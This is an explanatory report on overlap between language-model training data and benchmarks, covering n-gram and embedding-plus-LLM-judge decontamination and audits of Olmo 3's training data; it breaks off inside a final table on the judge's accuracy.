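# Overlap between training data and benchmarks after duplicate test items are removed

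## What it means for training data to overlap with a test

A benchmark is a fixed set of test items with a scoring rule, and a language model's score is usually the share of items it gets right. MBPP, for example, is a set of short Python exercises that an entry-level programmer could solve. Its cleaned-up version has 427 exercises. Each comes with test cases, so a program can run the model's code and mark it right or wrong. Developers use such scores to compare models, choose between training methods and announce progress. For all these uses, it matters whether the model was trained on the test items, which is hard to rule out when the training data includes much of the public web.

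Developers usually guard against overlap through decontamination, which means finding training examples that match test items and removing one or the other. The standard method is to search for shared n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive words or tokens (the word fragments a model reads). A long enough shared run suggests copied text. The technical report *K2-Horizon* (2026), on a family of open source language models, describes a search with runs of eight tokens. In the worst-affected part of the training data, 0.026% of documents matched.

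Percentages like that are shares of the training data, so even a small one can correspond to a much larger share of the test. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), a report on two Nvidia models, gives both figures. The developers also looked for paraphrases, translations and other derived samples, and removed about 0.09% of their post-training data (the examples that follow the initial training on general text). The removed data matched 6.0% of the benchmark questions, in 22 of 30 benchmarks.

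A training corpus and a benchmark can come from the same website or the same kind of exercise book without sharing a single item. Their similarity as collections, in topics, vocabulary, formats and task types, is called distributional overlap. Removing every duplicate would not eliminate this overlap or show how much of a gain in benchmark score depends on it.

### What a score estimates

*New Report* (2026), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), distinguishes two quantities that evaluators tend to confuse. Benchmark accuracy is performance on the questions in the benchmark. Generalized accuracy is performance across the wider population of similar questions that the benchmark samples. Generalized accuracy is more uncertain because a different sample would have given a somewhat different score. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of science questions, NIST found pairs of models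 that may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

Most of the difficulty comes from the word "similar". Suppose one group of writers, source P, produces a large pool of exercises. A developer splits the pool at random, trains a model on one part and tests it on n items from the other. The share correct, p, estimates the model's accuracy on further exercises from P, with a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n). For n = 427 and p = 0.5, that is about 2.4 percentage points (pp). Testing on more items from P would reduce the standard error.

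But adding more test items from P will not give an estimate of accuracy on a different source Q. The writers' favourite problems, their phrasing and the form of answer they expect appear in both the training and test halves of the pool. A model that has learned these habits in training scores higher on the test because of them. This gain is a legitimate part of the score if the claim is about accuracy on P.

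A score can therefore mislead in two ways. It overstates accuracy even on P if test items leaked into training. Even without leakage, readers may take a score that is accurate for P as evidence about Q. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, relate both problems to empirical risk minimization, the classical theory of learning from samples, which assumes that training and test data are strictly separate. In their view, nobody has yet tried to truly separate the two with language models.

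### One exercise and five degrees of overlap

Item 297 of MBPP reads: "Write a function to flatten a given nested list structure." Given the list [1, [2, 3], [[4], 5]], the function should return [1, 2, 3, 4, 5]. The benchmark's own solution keeps a stack of lists it has yet to unpack and reverses the result at the end.

Spiesberger and colleagues found equivalents of this item in the training data of Olmo 3, whose makers published its corpus. One, in a part of the pretraining data called Dolmino, is a function that goes through a list and calls itself whenever it reaches another list inside. Another, in the post-training data, Dolci, is a longer prompt that sets the same exercise with a worked example, and its answer also uses recursion. Neither repeats the benchmark's sentence or its stack, but a model that learned to solve either one could solve item 297.

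These finds fall in the middle of a scale. Some examples in the table below are real, and others are invented to fill out the scale.

| Degree of overlap | What the training data contain | For the list-flattening item |
|---|---|---|
| Exact duplicate | The test item word for word, apart from formatting | A web page with the MBPP sentence and its stack-based solution |
| Near copy | The item with small edits | The same solution with new variable names |
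| Semantic duplicate | An example with different wording whose solution also solves the item | The recursive functions in Dolmino and Dolci |
| Same task type | Other items of the same kind | A request for a function that keeps only the even numbers in a list |
| Same source or domain | Material from the same place or field | Python tutorials and code repositories |

Where a training example falls on this scale depends on the test item it is compared with. The even-numbers request is a real one from Dolci. Compared with item 297, it is just another short exercise about lists, but Spiesberger and colleagues list it as a duplicate of item 412. A corpus with enough exercises of one type will contain equivalents of many test items of that type, even if nobody intended it to. Spiesberger and colleagues found at least one equivalent for every item in MBPP.

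A training problem that asks for more than the test item counts as a semantic duplicate, because its solution contains the test item's solution, but a problem that asks for less does not. For example, an exercise in flattening a list and then sorting it would be a semantic duplicate of item 297, while an exercise in joining lists nested only one level deep would not.

The boundary between a semantic duplicate and an item of the same type is harder to draw. Dolci also has an exercise in adding up all the numbers in a list nested to any depth. The recursion is the same as for flattening, and only the last step differs. Careful annotators might disagree about whether it duplicates item 297. Such cases are common. When Spiesberger and colleagues sorted 1,200 of their MBPP duplicate pairs by form, 42.9% fell under "identical algorithm, different problem statement". Any reported rate of semantic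 duplication therefore depends partly on where this line is drawn.

The tools for detecting overlap also depend on how close the overlap is. N-gram matching works for exact duplicates and many near copies. For semantic duplicates, evaluators use embeddings, which are vectors that represent a text's meaning. Cosine similarity measures how closely two of these vectors point the same way, with a maximum score of 1. A high score only marks a pair of texts as a possible duplicate, so evaluators then use an LLM judge, a language model instructed to decide whether two items are equivalent. When the overlap is in task type or domain, there is no single item to delete. Removing everything similar to MBPP, for example, would remove beginners' Python from the training data.

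Overlap can also arise without training. An agent is a model that carries out a task in steps, usually with software tools. Some developers give their agents a mined library of skills, procedures or notes that they extracted from past runs or documents. If those past runs were on tasks like those in the test, the library overlaps with the test much as a training corpus would.

### Inflation is relative to a claim

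Dekoninck, Müller and Vechev (2024) argue in *ConStat* that contamination should be defined by its effect instead of its cause. They call a model contaminated when its benchmark performance is inflated and fails to generalize, whatever the reason. They point out that internet-scale data probably contain samples of almost any task, which blurs any threshold based on what the data include. A definition based on inclusion also overlooks a developer who trains many versions of a model and keeps the one with the best benchmark score, which can raise the score even if no test item enters the training data.

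The natural standard for judging the effect of overlap is the developer's claim. In this report, "residual inflation" means the part of a reported gain that remains after duplicate test items are removed but does not carry over to the tasks the claim is about.

Suppose a developer adds a large collection of short Python exercises to the training data, removes every duplicate of an MBPP item, and sees the model's MBPP score rise by 10 percentage points. The model's score on new exercises by other writers rises by a similar amount. If the claim is that the model "works better on short Python exercises", the gain is real. If the claim is that the same model "reasons better about programs", the evaluator has to test something else, perhaps finding faults in large, unfamiliar codebases. If performance there barely changes, most of the 10-point gain is inflation for that claim.

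A developer can thus remove residual inflation by making a narrower claim. This is a good approach as long as the developer gives readers that claim rather than a broader one.

### Splitting a gain into three parts

An experiment can show how far a gain travels. Seen items are benchmark items that have a duplicate in the training data, and unseen items are those that do not. A control benchmark is a second benchmark of a related ability, to which nobody matched the training data. Measure the gain on each, against the same model before the extra training, and then:

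- item-specific part = gain on seen items − gain on unseen items
- benchmark-specific part = gain on unseen items − gain on the control
- shared part = gain on the control

The three parts add up to the gain on the seen items. Dekoninck and colleagues similarly divide performance by whether it fails to carry over to rewordings of the test items, to new items from the same distribution, or to other benchmarks for the same task.

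Spiesberger and colleagues trained Olmo 3 on duplicates of half the items in a benchmark, then tested it on both halves and on a control benchmark. The table below shows the parts for three cases, computed from their accuracies. One case uses murder mysteries from MuSR, with the detective puzzles of TrueDetective as the control. The other two use MBPP, with HumanEval, another set of Python problems, as the control.

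| Training data | Gain on seen items | Gain on unseen items | Gain on control | Item-specific | Benchmark-specific | Shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MBPP, exact duplicates | 16.6 | 2.4 | −6.1 | 14.2 | 8.5 | −6.1 |
| MuSR, semantic duplicates (same plot, new story) | 19.8 | 20.2 | 1.0 | −0.4 | 19.2 | 1.0 |
| MBPP, semantic duplicates | 8.7 | 7.2 | 11.7 | 1.5 | −4.5 | 11.7 |

*All figures in percentage points.*

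Training on exact duplicates of MBPP items mostly improved the model's performance on those items. Training on reworded mysteries raised scores as much on mysteries the model had never seen in any form as on those it had seen reworded, but hardly at all on TrueDetective. Spiesberger and colleagues call this pattern shallow generalization, meaning a gain that extends to unseen items of the same benchmark but not to related benchmarks. With semantic duplicates of MBPP, scores rose more on the control than on MBPP itself.

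The split helps interpret results, but it is easy to read too much into it. The accuracies behind the table have standard errors of roughly 2 to 4 points, so the 8.5 in the top row, which comes mostly from a dip in the HumanEval score, may well be noise. The 1.0 for MuSR is also weak evidence, because the control, TrueDetective, is nearly too hard for Olmo 3, which scores about 28% where guessing would give about 24%. Such a control might not show an improvement that did transfer. A large shared part doesn't prove a broad ability either. HumanEval also consists of short Python functions, so the 11.7 could come from practice at writing them.

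Accuracies on different benchmarks also do not share a scale, and better data would not fix this. Five points on an easy test are not equivalent to five on a hard one. Dekoninck and colleagues therefore score a set of reference models on both benchmarks. They find the tested model's percentile among these models on the reference benchmark, then take the score at the same percentile on the original benchmark as the expected score. This is H(s) = F⁻¹(G(s)), where s is the tested model's score on the reference benchmark, and G and F give the share of reference models at or below a given score on the reference and original benchmarks, respectively.

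In an illustration by Dekoninck and colleagues, a model scores 60% on the reference benchmark, which corresponds to an expected 37% on the original. It scores 72% on the original, 35 points more than expected, whereas subtracting one score from the other gives a gap of 12. The reference models used for this correction may also be contaminated, but Dekoninck and colleagues note that this makes the test less likely to flag an uncontaminated model.

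### Whether the remainder is a fault

Researchers disagree about whether a developer has done anything wrong when a model's gain on a benchmark doesn't come from duplicate test items but is mostly specific to that benchmark. In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024) argue that the developer has not. They use "training on the test task" to mean training on the same kind of data as the benchmark, without its test items. Their examples include using question-answering templates in pretraining and choosing pretraining data by its effect on benchmark scores. They write that the practice is "not a malpractice", since models learn to predict the next token but people want them to answer questions, and they see no reason for developers not to train for this.

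Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues compare training for a benchmark's task to training at altitude for the 1968 Olympics, which were held in Mexico City at 2,340 metres. Runners who had trained at altitude had an advantage, and the organizers responded by letting everybody train that way. The researchers are concerned about comparing models that have had different amounts of practice, so they would give every model the same task-specific training before the test. This makes the comparison fairer, but leaves open whether the model with the highest score is better at anything other than the test.

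A bolder position is that the practice is desirable. If developers bring all common tasks into the training distribution, users will seldom ask for anything outside it, so a model's performance there hardly matters. Spiesberger and colleagues raise this as a fundamental objection to their own project, and concede that the practical usefulness of language models may support it. The essay *AI in 2025* (2025) describes that year's progress as consistent with this approach. Its author guessed, with low confidence, that the apparent progress came in equal parts from real general capability, hidden contamination, training aimed at benchmarks, and training aimed at a narrow set of useful tasks.

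Others doubt that training data can cover enough. In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, Ilya Sutskever of the AI company SSI compared two students. One practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours, and the other does well after 100. Sutskever expects the second to have the better career, and said that current models resemble the first. The analogy explains how a model could score very high on a test and still do mediocre work, though it is not a measurement. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, told Patel that year that the world is too big for anyone to teach a model all of it in advance, because every job has its own clients with their own preferences.

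How much overlap matters depends largely on how often users bring tasks that the developers did not foresee. A user who needs a nested list flattened is served just as well if the model learned how to do it from the Dolci training data. But the model might do much worse on a strange old codebase, and an MBPP score gives little indication of how much worse.

Spiesberger and colleagues accept the objection as valid, with two conditions. They say that even perfect interpolation between training examples may not be equivalent in practice to handling new kinds of tasks. They add that developers who give up the usual separation of training and test data should state this explicitly, because readers who still assume that separation will take a measure of coverage as a measure of generalization.

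## Searching the training data for copied test items

When a search for shared n-grams finds a long match, anyone can check it by reading the two texts side by side. But the results depend on several choices that developers make differently.

### The steps of a string search

1. Choose which fields of the test item to compare. A question, its answer options and its accompanying passage can each appear in the training data without the others. Kim, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data*, joined the passage, question and options, and left out the answer.
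2. Normalise both texts, so that trivial differences don't hide a copy. This usually means deleting punctuation and extra spaces, and often converting everything to lower case.
3. Cut each test item into n-grams. An item of m words has m − n + 1 of them, so a 40-word question has 28 runs of 13 words.
4. Put the test items' n-grams in an index and look up the n-grams of the training data in it. The test items go into the index because there are far fewer of them. The index that Kim and colleagues built covered 303,139 items from 12 benchmarks.
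5. Decide how much has to match. Some developers act on a single shared n-gram, and others require most of the item.
6. Remove the matching training documents before training. If the model already exists, remove the matching test items instead and recompute the score.

The best-known rules come from the reports on OpenAI's GPT-3 (2020) and GPT-4 (2023) and Meta's Llama 2 (2023).

| Rule | What counts as a match | What the developers did about it |
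|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | A run of 13 words, in lower case and without punctuation, that also occurs in a test item | Cut the run, with a 200-character window around it, out of the training document |
| GPT-4 | Any of three random 50-character stretches of the test item, after deleting spaces and symbols from both texts | Dropped the item from the test and recomputed the score |
| Llama 2 | A token counts as contaminated if it is part of a shared run of more than 10 tokens, and an item counts as "dirty" if at least 80% of its tokens are contaminated | Compared scores on dirty and clean items |

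Each of these rules has a weakness. Under the GPT-3 rule, one quoted sentence is enough for a match. The GPT-4 rule relies on sampling, so if the training data contain half of a long item, there is roughly a one in eight chance that all three sampled stretches fall in the other half and the rule misses the overlap. The 80% criterion can be met when only an item's passage is on the web. If the passage has 200 words and the question has 20, about 91% of the item matches.

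A fourth approach compares whole texts. Let A and B be the sets of n-grams in two texts. Their Jaccard similarity is the number of n-grams they share divided by the number that occur in either:

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

Calculating the Jaccard similarity J, the share of two texts' distinct n-grams that appear in both, would take too long for every pair of texts in a large corpus, so developers estimate it with a method called MinHash. A hash function gives each n-gram an effectively random number, and the program keeps only the smallest number from each text. Every n-gram in the combined set is equally likely to have the smallest number, and the two texts' minimums match exactly when that n-gram is in both, so the probability of a match is J. The program repeats this with k hash functions and uses the share of matches to estimate J, with a standard error of √(J(1 − J)/k). For J = 0.8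 and k = 128, the standard error is about 0.035.

Jaccard similarity works well for texts of similar length, such as two prompts, but badly for a short question on a long web page. If a 1,000-word page contains a 40-word question in full, the two share 28 of the page's 988 runs of 13 words, so J is only about 0.03. A developer who removes pairs with J ≥ 0.8 would leave that page in. Containment avoids this problem by dividing by the number of runs in the test item alone, |A ∩ B| / |A|, which equals 1 in this example.

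### A small example

Suppose the evaluator flags any training text that shares at least one run of five words with a test item. The earlier list-flattening exercise, "Write a function to flatten a given nested list structure," has ten words and therefore six such runs. A second, invented test item pairs the passage "Mount Kenya is the highest mountain in Kenya and the second highest in Africa after Kilimanjaro" with the question "Is Mount Kenya taller than Kilimanjaro?" Together, the passage and question have 18 runs.

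| Training text | Test item | Shared runs | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A web page with "Exercise 12: write a function to flatten a given nested list structure!" | List flattening | 6 of 6 | Flagged, correctly |
| The recursive function in Olmo 3's pretraining data, with the comment "A flattened list of all elements" | List flattening | 0 of 6 | Passes, although its code solves the item |
| An encyclopedia page with the sentence about Mount Kenya | Mount Kenya | 12 of 18 | Flagged, although the page doesn't have the question |

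The third match is harmless because the model gets the passage during the test anyway.

Longer runs produce fewer accidental matches but would make this search worse. The list-flattening sentence has fewer than 13 words, so a search for 13-word runs would miss even the exact copy unless the evaluator joined the sentence to its solution. The Mount Kenya page would still match, with 4 of 10 runs. Under the GPT-4 rule, a text with fewer than 50 characters has to match in full. This applies to the list-flattening sentence, which has 48 characters without its spaces and full stop.

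### What recent audits have found

Kim and colleagues ran a 13-word search on samples of up to a million documents from each of four pretraining corpora. For nine of the 12 benchmarks, fewer than 0.3% of items had a match in any sample. The other three were BoolQ (yes-or-no questions about a passage), SciQ (science questions) and MMLU (multiple-choice questions on many academic subjects).

| Corpus | BoolQ | SciQ | MMLU | Highest of the other nine |
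|---|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | 11.25 | 4.91 | 1.39 | 0.29 |
| DCLM | 3.07 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.12 |
| C4 | 3.14 | 0.25 | 0.37 | 0.12 |
| OpenWebText | 5.35 | 0.15 | 0.58 | 0.06 |

*Percentage of benchmark items with at least one 13-word match.*

All three benchmarks have the most matches in FineWeb-Edu, a collection of web pages chosen for their educational value. Kim and colleagues attribute the matches to encyclopedic passages that the corpus and the benchmarks share, as in the Mount Kenya example. This explanation is convincing for BoolQ, because a copied passage doesn't include the benchmark's yes-or-no answer. They are more cautious about SciQ and MMLU, where the corpus with the most matches also produced the models with the highest scores. The percentages are minimums, because a search of the full corpora could only find more matches.

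They then tried both kinds of removal on DCLM. They dropped 161 of 36,934 test items because they matched training data. Separately, they removed roughly 800,000 of 630 million training documents (0.13%) that matched test items, and a new search of samples found no remaining matches. Most of the accuracy gain they were investigating remained after both kinds of removal.

Post-training data can overlap much more, because developers often assemble it from public collections of questions and exercises. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, compared Olmo 3's post-training data with 15 evaluation tasks, also using 13-grams. Nine tasks overlapped by 2% or less. The other six, which included HumanEval and two sets of mathematics problems, overlapped by 7% to 30%. Karouzos and colleagues traced this to upstream data shared by the training sets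 and the benchmarks. They kept the six tasks, flagged them, and checked that their findings followed the same pattern on the other nine.

MBPP was among the nine tasks with little 13-gram overlap, but Spiesberger and colleagues found an equivalent of every MBPP item in Olmo 3's training data. An evaluator with only the 13-gram result would have considered MBPP one of the safer choices.

*Synthesizing Instruction-Tuning Datasets with Contrastive Decoding* (Ichinose, Ma and colleagues, 2026) also reports a high count. Its method, CoDIT, generates responses to instructions that people typed into public chatbots, and other models then train on the results. The paper compares these instructions with the prompts of three benchmarks for chat assistants. The instructions included exact copies of 26 of the 80 prompts in MT-Bench and 23.7% of those in AlpacaEval 2.0, but only 0.2% of those in WildBench.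 With near copies included, the shares rose to 51%, 39% and 2%. One plausible reason is that people paste well-known test prompts into a chatbot to see how it does.

Ichinose and colleagues filtered out the overlapping instructions and retrained Llama-3.1-8B on 80,000 examples from each filtered dataset. The models trained on CoDIT data still scored higher than those trained on competing datasets. This is better evidence than rescoring, since the new models never trained on the flagged instructions. The comparison covers AlpacaEval and WildBench but not MT-Bench, where the overlap was largest.

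Their near-copy measure also uses 13-grams, but of characters, so the term "13-gram check" can refer to very different searches. Thirteen characters are only two or three words. They removed a training instruction if its similarity to a benchmark prompt was at least 0.8, whereas Kim and colleagues counted an item if it shared even one run of 13 words.

### How to read a recomputed score

In *FlexiSLM*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared the text of the training prompts for their speech-to-speech language model with eight evaluation sets. A test prompt counted as an exact match if it appeared inside a training prompt after normalisation. They found matches for 201 of the 553 prompts in SD-QA, 60 of the 300 in Llama Questions, and at most 1.5% in each of the other six sets. The matches were mostly short factual questions, such as "What is the capital of New Zealand?" Such questions appear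 in many collections, so a match doesn't show that anybody copied the benchmark.

They also counted near copies by Jaccard similarity (J) over 5-grams. For TriviaQA, a set of 1,000 trivia questions, loosening the threshold raised the count about tenfold, from 7 exact matches to 16 at J ≥ 0.9, 30 at J ≥ 0.8 and 73 at J ≥ 0.7.

Li and colleagues then removed the exact matches, but not the near copies, and recomputed the scores. FlexiSLM's overall score fell from 67.2 to 65.9, and the ranking of all 12 model configurations stayed the same. They conclude that the overlap doesn't determine how the configurations compare.

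The ranking doesn't show changes in the gaps between models, though. One version of FlexiSLM that uses fewer tokens per second of speech led Qwen2.5-Omni by 1.0 point before the duplicate test items were removed and by 0.2 points afterwards.

The size of the fall is hard to interpret without a comparison. Removing easy questions lowers every model's score, whether or not the model trained on them. If a share m of the items are seen items, then:

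score on all items − score on unseen items = m × (score on seen items − score on unseen items)

On SD-QA, m is 0.36 and FlexiSLM's score fell from 60 to 50, which implies that it scored about 28 points higher on seen items than on unseen ones. The six other models in the comparison fell by 2 to 6 points, which implies gaps of roughly 6 to 17 points. Most of FlexiSLM's gap may therefore arise because the seen questions are easier, but the excess over the other models' gaps suggests that training on those questions helped. The other models may have trained on some of the same questions, in which case the comparison understates the effect.

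The formula also shows why recomputing the score reveals little when few items match. If 0.3% of a benchmark's items have a copy, removing them changes the score by at most about 0.3 points, so a stable score mostly confirms that there were few matches.

### Copies that the search should have caught

ZebraLogic is a benchmark of 1,000 logic grid puzzles, in which the solver works out, for instance, who lives in which house. While searching Olmo 3's training data for reworded puzzles, Spiesberger and colleagues found at least 49.5% of the test set word for word. The copies were in the data for the reinforcement learning stage, where a model learns from rewards for correct answers. Among puzzles with a grid of 4×4 or larger, the share was 70% or more. Olmo's developers had reported a ZebraLogic score for the model, and have since fixed the error.

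The published procedure for Olmo 3 starts with 13-gram matching, which is very unlikely to miss a puzzle copied verbatim. Presumably the search left out either this dataset or this benchmark. The cause matters to an evaluator because changing n or the threshold would not have helped.

Olmo 3 scored 18% on ZebraLogic after supervised fine-tuning, 28.4% after training on preferences between answers, and 32.9% after reinforcement learning. Spiesberger and colleagues found no duplicates in the preference data, so they credit the first rise to better general reasoning. They think the second probably came from training on the test puzzles. That is plausible, but they did not repeat the reinforcement learning without the puzzles, and the other training problems in that stage could account for some of the 4.5-point rise.

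OpenAI disclosed in 2020 that a bug had made its filter for GPT-3's training data miss some overlaps with benchmarks, and that retraining the model would have cost too much.

Developers can also be wrong about what they trained on. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5 first stated that the model had trained only on the public training set of ARC-AGI-1, a benchmark of visual puzzles. In a correction dated November 24, Anthropic explained that the training data were a reshuffled mixture of the public training and test sets. It also replaced a chart of scores on the public test set with one of scores on a semi-private set. Anthropic did not train on the semi-private set, so the mistake doesn't affect the new scores. Keeping those items out of public view protected the scores without relying on anyone's search or record-keeping.

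To make the search easier, benchmark authors put a canary string, a unique sequence of characters, in every file of a benchmark. Developers can then find and discard the files without comparing any items. The practice started with the benchmark collection BIG-bench. According to the LessWrong post *reasons to care about canary strings*, it is unclear whether this has worked, since Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 can both reproduce the BIG-bench string. Their training data therefore included documents with the string, but this doesn't show that it included test items, because the string also appears in blog posts about evaluation. Filtering for the string also misses copies of test items posted without it.

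### What laboratories disclose

Spiesberger and colleagues collected the decontamination methods from nine model releases. Nearly all used string matching. The n-gram lengths ranged from 10 for DeepSeek-R1 to 20 for Claude Opus 4.5, and 13 was the most common. Only the Gemini 2.5 report mentioned a check based on meaning, and it didn't explain how the check worked. They add that most newer releases either omit the subject or refer readers to older reports.

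Developers' reports from 2026 vary. Those on K2-Horizon and Nemotron both give figures for what the searches found, while Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 has a section on decontamination.

The online summary *Benchmark Contamination* reports that Anthropic filtered the whole training corpus of Claude Mythos Preview, another of its 2026 models, including images. It compared the images by perceptual hash, a short code that stays nearly the same when someone resizes or recompresses a picture. According to the summary, some leakage is still inevitable because public benchmarks draw on widely copied material such as open source code and university exams. Anthropic therefore also checks the finished model. For SWE-bench, a benchmark of software repairs, it has Claude compare each repair the model writes with the official one and look for signs of memorization.

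To judge a statement such as "we decontaminated our training data", a reader needs to know the fields, the unit and length of the n-grams, the threshold, which datasets and benchmarks the search covered, and the share of test items that matched. The ZebraLogic case shows why a report should list the datasets and benchmarks.

### How much string matching removes

Even a correct search finds only shared text. To measure what it misses, Spiesberger and colleagues used embeddings and an LLM judge to find semantic duplicates of test items in Olmo 3's training data. They then reproduced several published procedures and counted how many of these duplicates each one would have removed.

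| Method | CodeForces | MBPP |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4: 50-character match | 6.52 | 0.27 |
| GPT-3: 13-gram overlap | 6.09 | 0.10 |
| Olmo 3: full procedure | 5.83 | 0.10 |
| Claude Opus 4.5: full procedure | 0.78 | 0.04 |
| MinHash (J ≥ 0.8) with 13-gram containment | 0.09 | 0.00 |
| Detection of copied code | not run | 0.21 |
| Code embeddings (similarity ≥ 0.8) | not run | 0.20 |
| All methods together | 10.87 | 0.57 |

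*Percentage of known duplicate pairs that each method removes. CodeForces is a set of competitive programming problems.*

No single method removed more than about one pair in 15. On CodeForces, the methods combined removed considerably more pairs than the best single method, so they catch partly different pairs, and running several is worthwhile. On MBPP, even the combined methods removed less than 1% of the pairs.

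Olmo 3's developers had already run their own search, and had probably removed many of the easiest matches before Spiesberger and colleagues started. The percentages in the table therefore measure how much a second search of the same kind would add, which is very little, rather than the share of all duplicates that string matching catches.

Some of the missed pairs were close to copies. Spiesberger and colleagues classed 15.3% of the CodeForces pairs as nearly word-for-word restatements, more than all the methods together removed. A looser threshold or shorter n-grams might catch some of these while also flagging more harmless text.

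Loosening the matching rules helps much less with the remaining items. Item 131 of MBPP asks for a Python function that reverses only the vowels in a string, and its equivalent in the training data is a Java program with no problem statement. Item 475 asks for a function that sorts a dictionary by value, and its equivalent is a few lines of Python under a comment in Chinese. A rule loose enough to match either pair would also match a lot of ordinary code.

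## Searching for reworded and equivalent test items

To find the duplicates that string searches miss, an evaluator has to compare what the texts ask for, but there are too many pairs to read. MBPP's test split has 257 exercises, so comparing each with 350 million training texts would take about 90 billion comparisons. Evaluators usually filter the pairs with a fast comparison, then use a more careful one on those that remain.

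### Retrieve, then judge

Yang, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples*, proposed the following procedure:

1. Compute an embedding for every training example and every test item.
2. For each test item, take the k training examples with the highest cosine similarity.
3. Show an LLM judge each of these pairs and ask whether the training example is a reworded version of the test item.
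4. Remove the training examples that the judge accepts.

A duplicate only has to be among the k texts whose embeddings are closest to the test item's. The number of judgements is k times the number of test items, regardless of the size of the training data.

To test the procedure, Yang and colleagues had a language model reword or translate items from MMLU and the Python benchmark HumanEval. They then assembled sets of 200 pairs, half real duplicates and half random, and measured each method's F1 score. F1 ranges from 0 to 1 and equals 2TP/(2TP + FP + FN), where TP is the number of duplicates found, FP the number of false alarms and FN the number of duplicates missed. The table shows the results for MMLU's US history questions.

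| Method | Original wording | Reworded in English | Translated into Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10-gram matching | 0.816 | 0 | 0 |
| English embeddings, fixed threshold | 0.980 | 0.805 | 0 |
| Multilingual embeddings, fixed threshold | 0.990 | 0.111 | 0.985 |
| Embeddings with an LLM judge | 1 | 0.970 | 0.980 |

The zeros for 10-gram matching result partly from the test's design. When a reworded item still triggered a detector such as n-gram overlap, Yang and colleagues had the model reword it again, so the test set consists of items that string matching misses. The table shows that a judge can recognise such items, but not how often ordinary rewording gets past a filter. N-gram matching also raises false alarms. If the 10-gram search found all 100 original items, its score of 0.816 implies that it also flagged about 45 of the 100 random pairs. Multiple-choice questions are prone to such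 false alarms because different questions can have the same list of answer options.

Reworded test items are worth finding because training on them can raise a model's score on the original items. Training on reworded items from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, raised Llama 2 13B's score on the originals from 28.7% to 95.3%.

Yang and colleagues then searched public training sets. In CodeAlpaca, 20,000 coding examples written by an OpenAI model, they found reworded versions of 21 of the 164 HumanEval problems (12.8%), although they showed the judge only the closest match for each problem. A 4 GB subset of The Stack, a collection of public code, contained reworded versions of 31 (18.9%). Some benchmarks overlap with their own training sets. One test question in MATH, a set of competition math problems, asks how many three-digit positive integers are multiples of 11, and a training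 question asks how many positive 3-digit numbers are divisible by 11. The judge found 79 such cases among the 5,000 test questions in MATH.

### Why similarity alone is not enough

Skipping the judge and removing everything above a similarity threshold would take less computation, but the right threshold depends on the subject. Yang and colleagues found that a threshold of 0.8 may work for MMLU's abstract algebra questions but misses reworded sociology questions. A threshold of 0.4 wrongly flags many unrelated algebra questions.

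Reworded test items are especially difficult to find in narrow fields. Weerawardhena, Kassianik and colleagues (2025), in *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-8B-Instruct Technical Report*, compared public post-training datasets with cybersecurity benchmarks. Embedding similarity alone flagged 28% of the questions in CyberMetric-500 as having a match in the general-purpose dataset Tülu 3. Checking the matches with an LLM judge reduced the share to 0.6%. For the dataset Alpaca, the share fell from 33.2% to 2.2%. Weerawardhena and colleagues suggest that embedding models are trained on little security text, and so may give high similarity scores to texts that share only jargon.

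The dataset Primus-Reasoning provides a check on the search because it was built from tasks in the benchmark CTIBench. A working search should find a lot of overlap between the two.

| Part of CTIBench | Exact match | Embedding similarity | Similarity checked by an LLM judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | 33.4 | 13.5 | 10.2 |
| Root cause mapping | 83.1 | 91.5 | 74.9 |
| Severity prediction | 83.1 | 78.4 | 72.6 |

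*Percentage of benchmark items flagged in Primus-Reasoning.*

All the methods found the overlap, but the embedding search with a judge found less of it than exact matching did, and less than a third as much on the multiple-choice questions. One possible reason is that an embedding represents a whole text, so a question inside a longer prompt may not look similar to the question alone. Because an embedding search can miss plain copies, evaluators should also run a string search.

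### The search of Olmo 3's training data

Spiesberger and colleagues applied the two-stage method to Olmo 3 on a much larger scale. They sampled 1% of the two pretraining collections, Dolma (6 TB) and Dolmino (250 GB), keeping the proportions of the sources within each. They also searched all the post-training data, which consist of about 2 million prompts with responses, 260,000 preference pairs and 169,000 prompts for reinforcement learning. In total, they compared each test item with roughly 350 million texts.

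For each item, they selected the 0.1% of texts in each of the five datasets with the highest cosine similarity. They sent up to 100 of these per dataset, either the closest or a random sample, to a judge, Google's Gemini 3 Flash. An item could therefore receive up to 500 judgements. For each pair of item and text, the judge had to choose a type of match, explain its choice and state its confidence. A second judging step re-examined selected matches, using instructions that included the first judge's reasoning and a warning that it might be wrong.

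The search found at least one duplicate for every MBPP item and for 75.9% of the 468 CodeForces problems (78% in an earlier version of the paper). It found none for MuSR's murder mysteries. The closest texts had a similarity of only about 0.40, and none of the ones the researchers read resembled a MuSR problem. For ZebraLogic, the researchers found exact copies in the reinforcement learning data but few reworded puzzles.

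Spiesberger and colleagues found duplicates for many more CodeForces problems when they checked more matches per dataset. When they counted only the closest match in each dataset, 90% of MBPP items had a duplicate, but only 28% of CodeForces problems did. With 100 matches per dataset, the CodeForces share rose above three quarters. Judging only the closest match, as Yang and colleagues did with CodeAlpaca, would have missed most of the affected problems.

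No single similarity threshold would have separated the duplicates from harmless text. Below a similarity of about 0.35, fewer than 1% of the judged pairs were duplicates. The rate rose steeply between 0.4 and 0.7, and above 0.8 it was 60–85%. A filter set at 0.8 would therefore delete some harmless text and leave many duplicates in place.

### How far to trust the judge

To measure the judge's errors, Spiesberger and colleagues labelled a small set of pairs by hand, about 20 for most types of match, and ran the judge on each pair ten times.

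| Label given by hand | MBPP | CodeForces |
|---|---|---|
| Equivalent task | 96.5 | 100 |
| Training problem asks for more than the test item | 83.5 | 69.6 |
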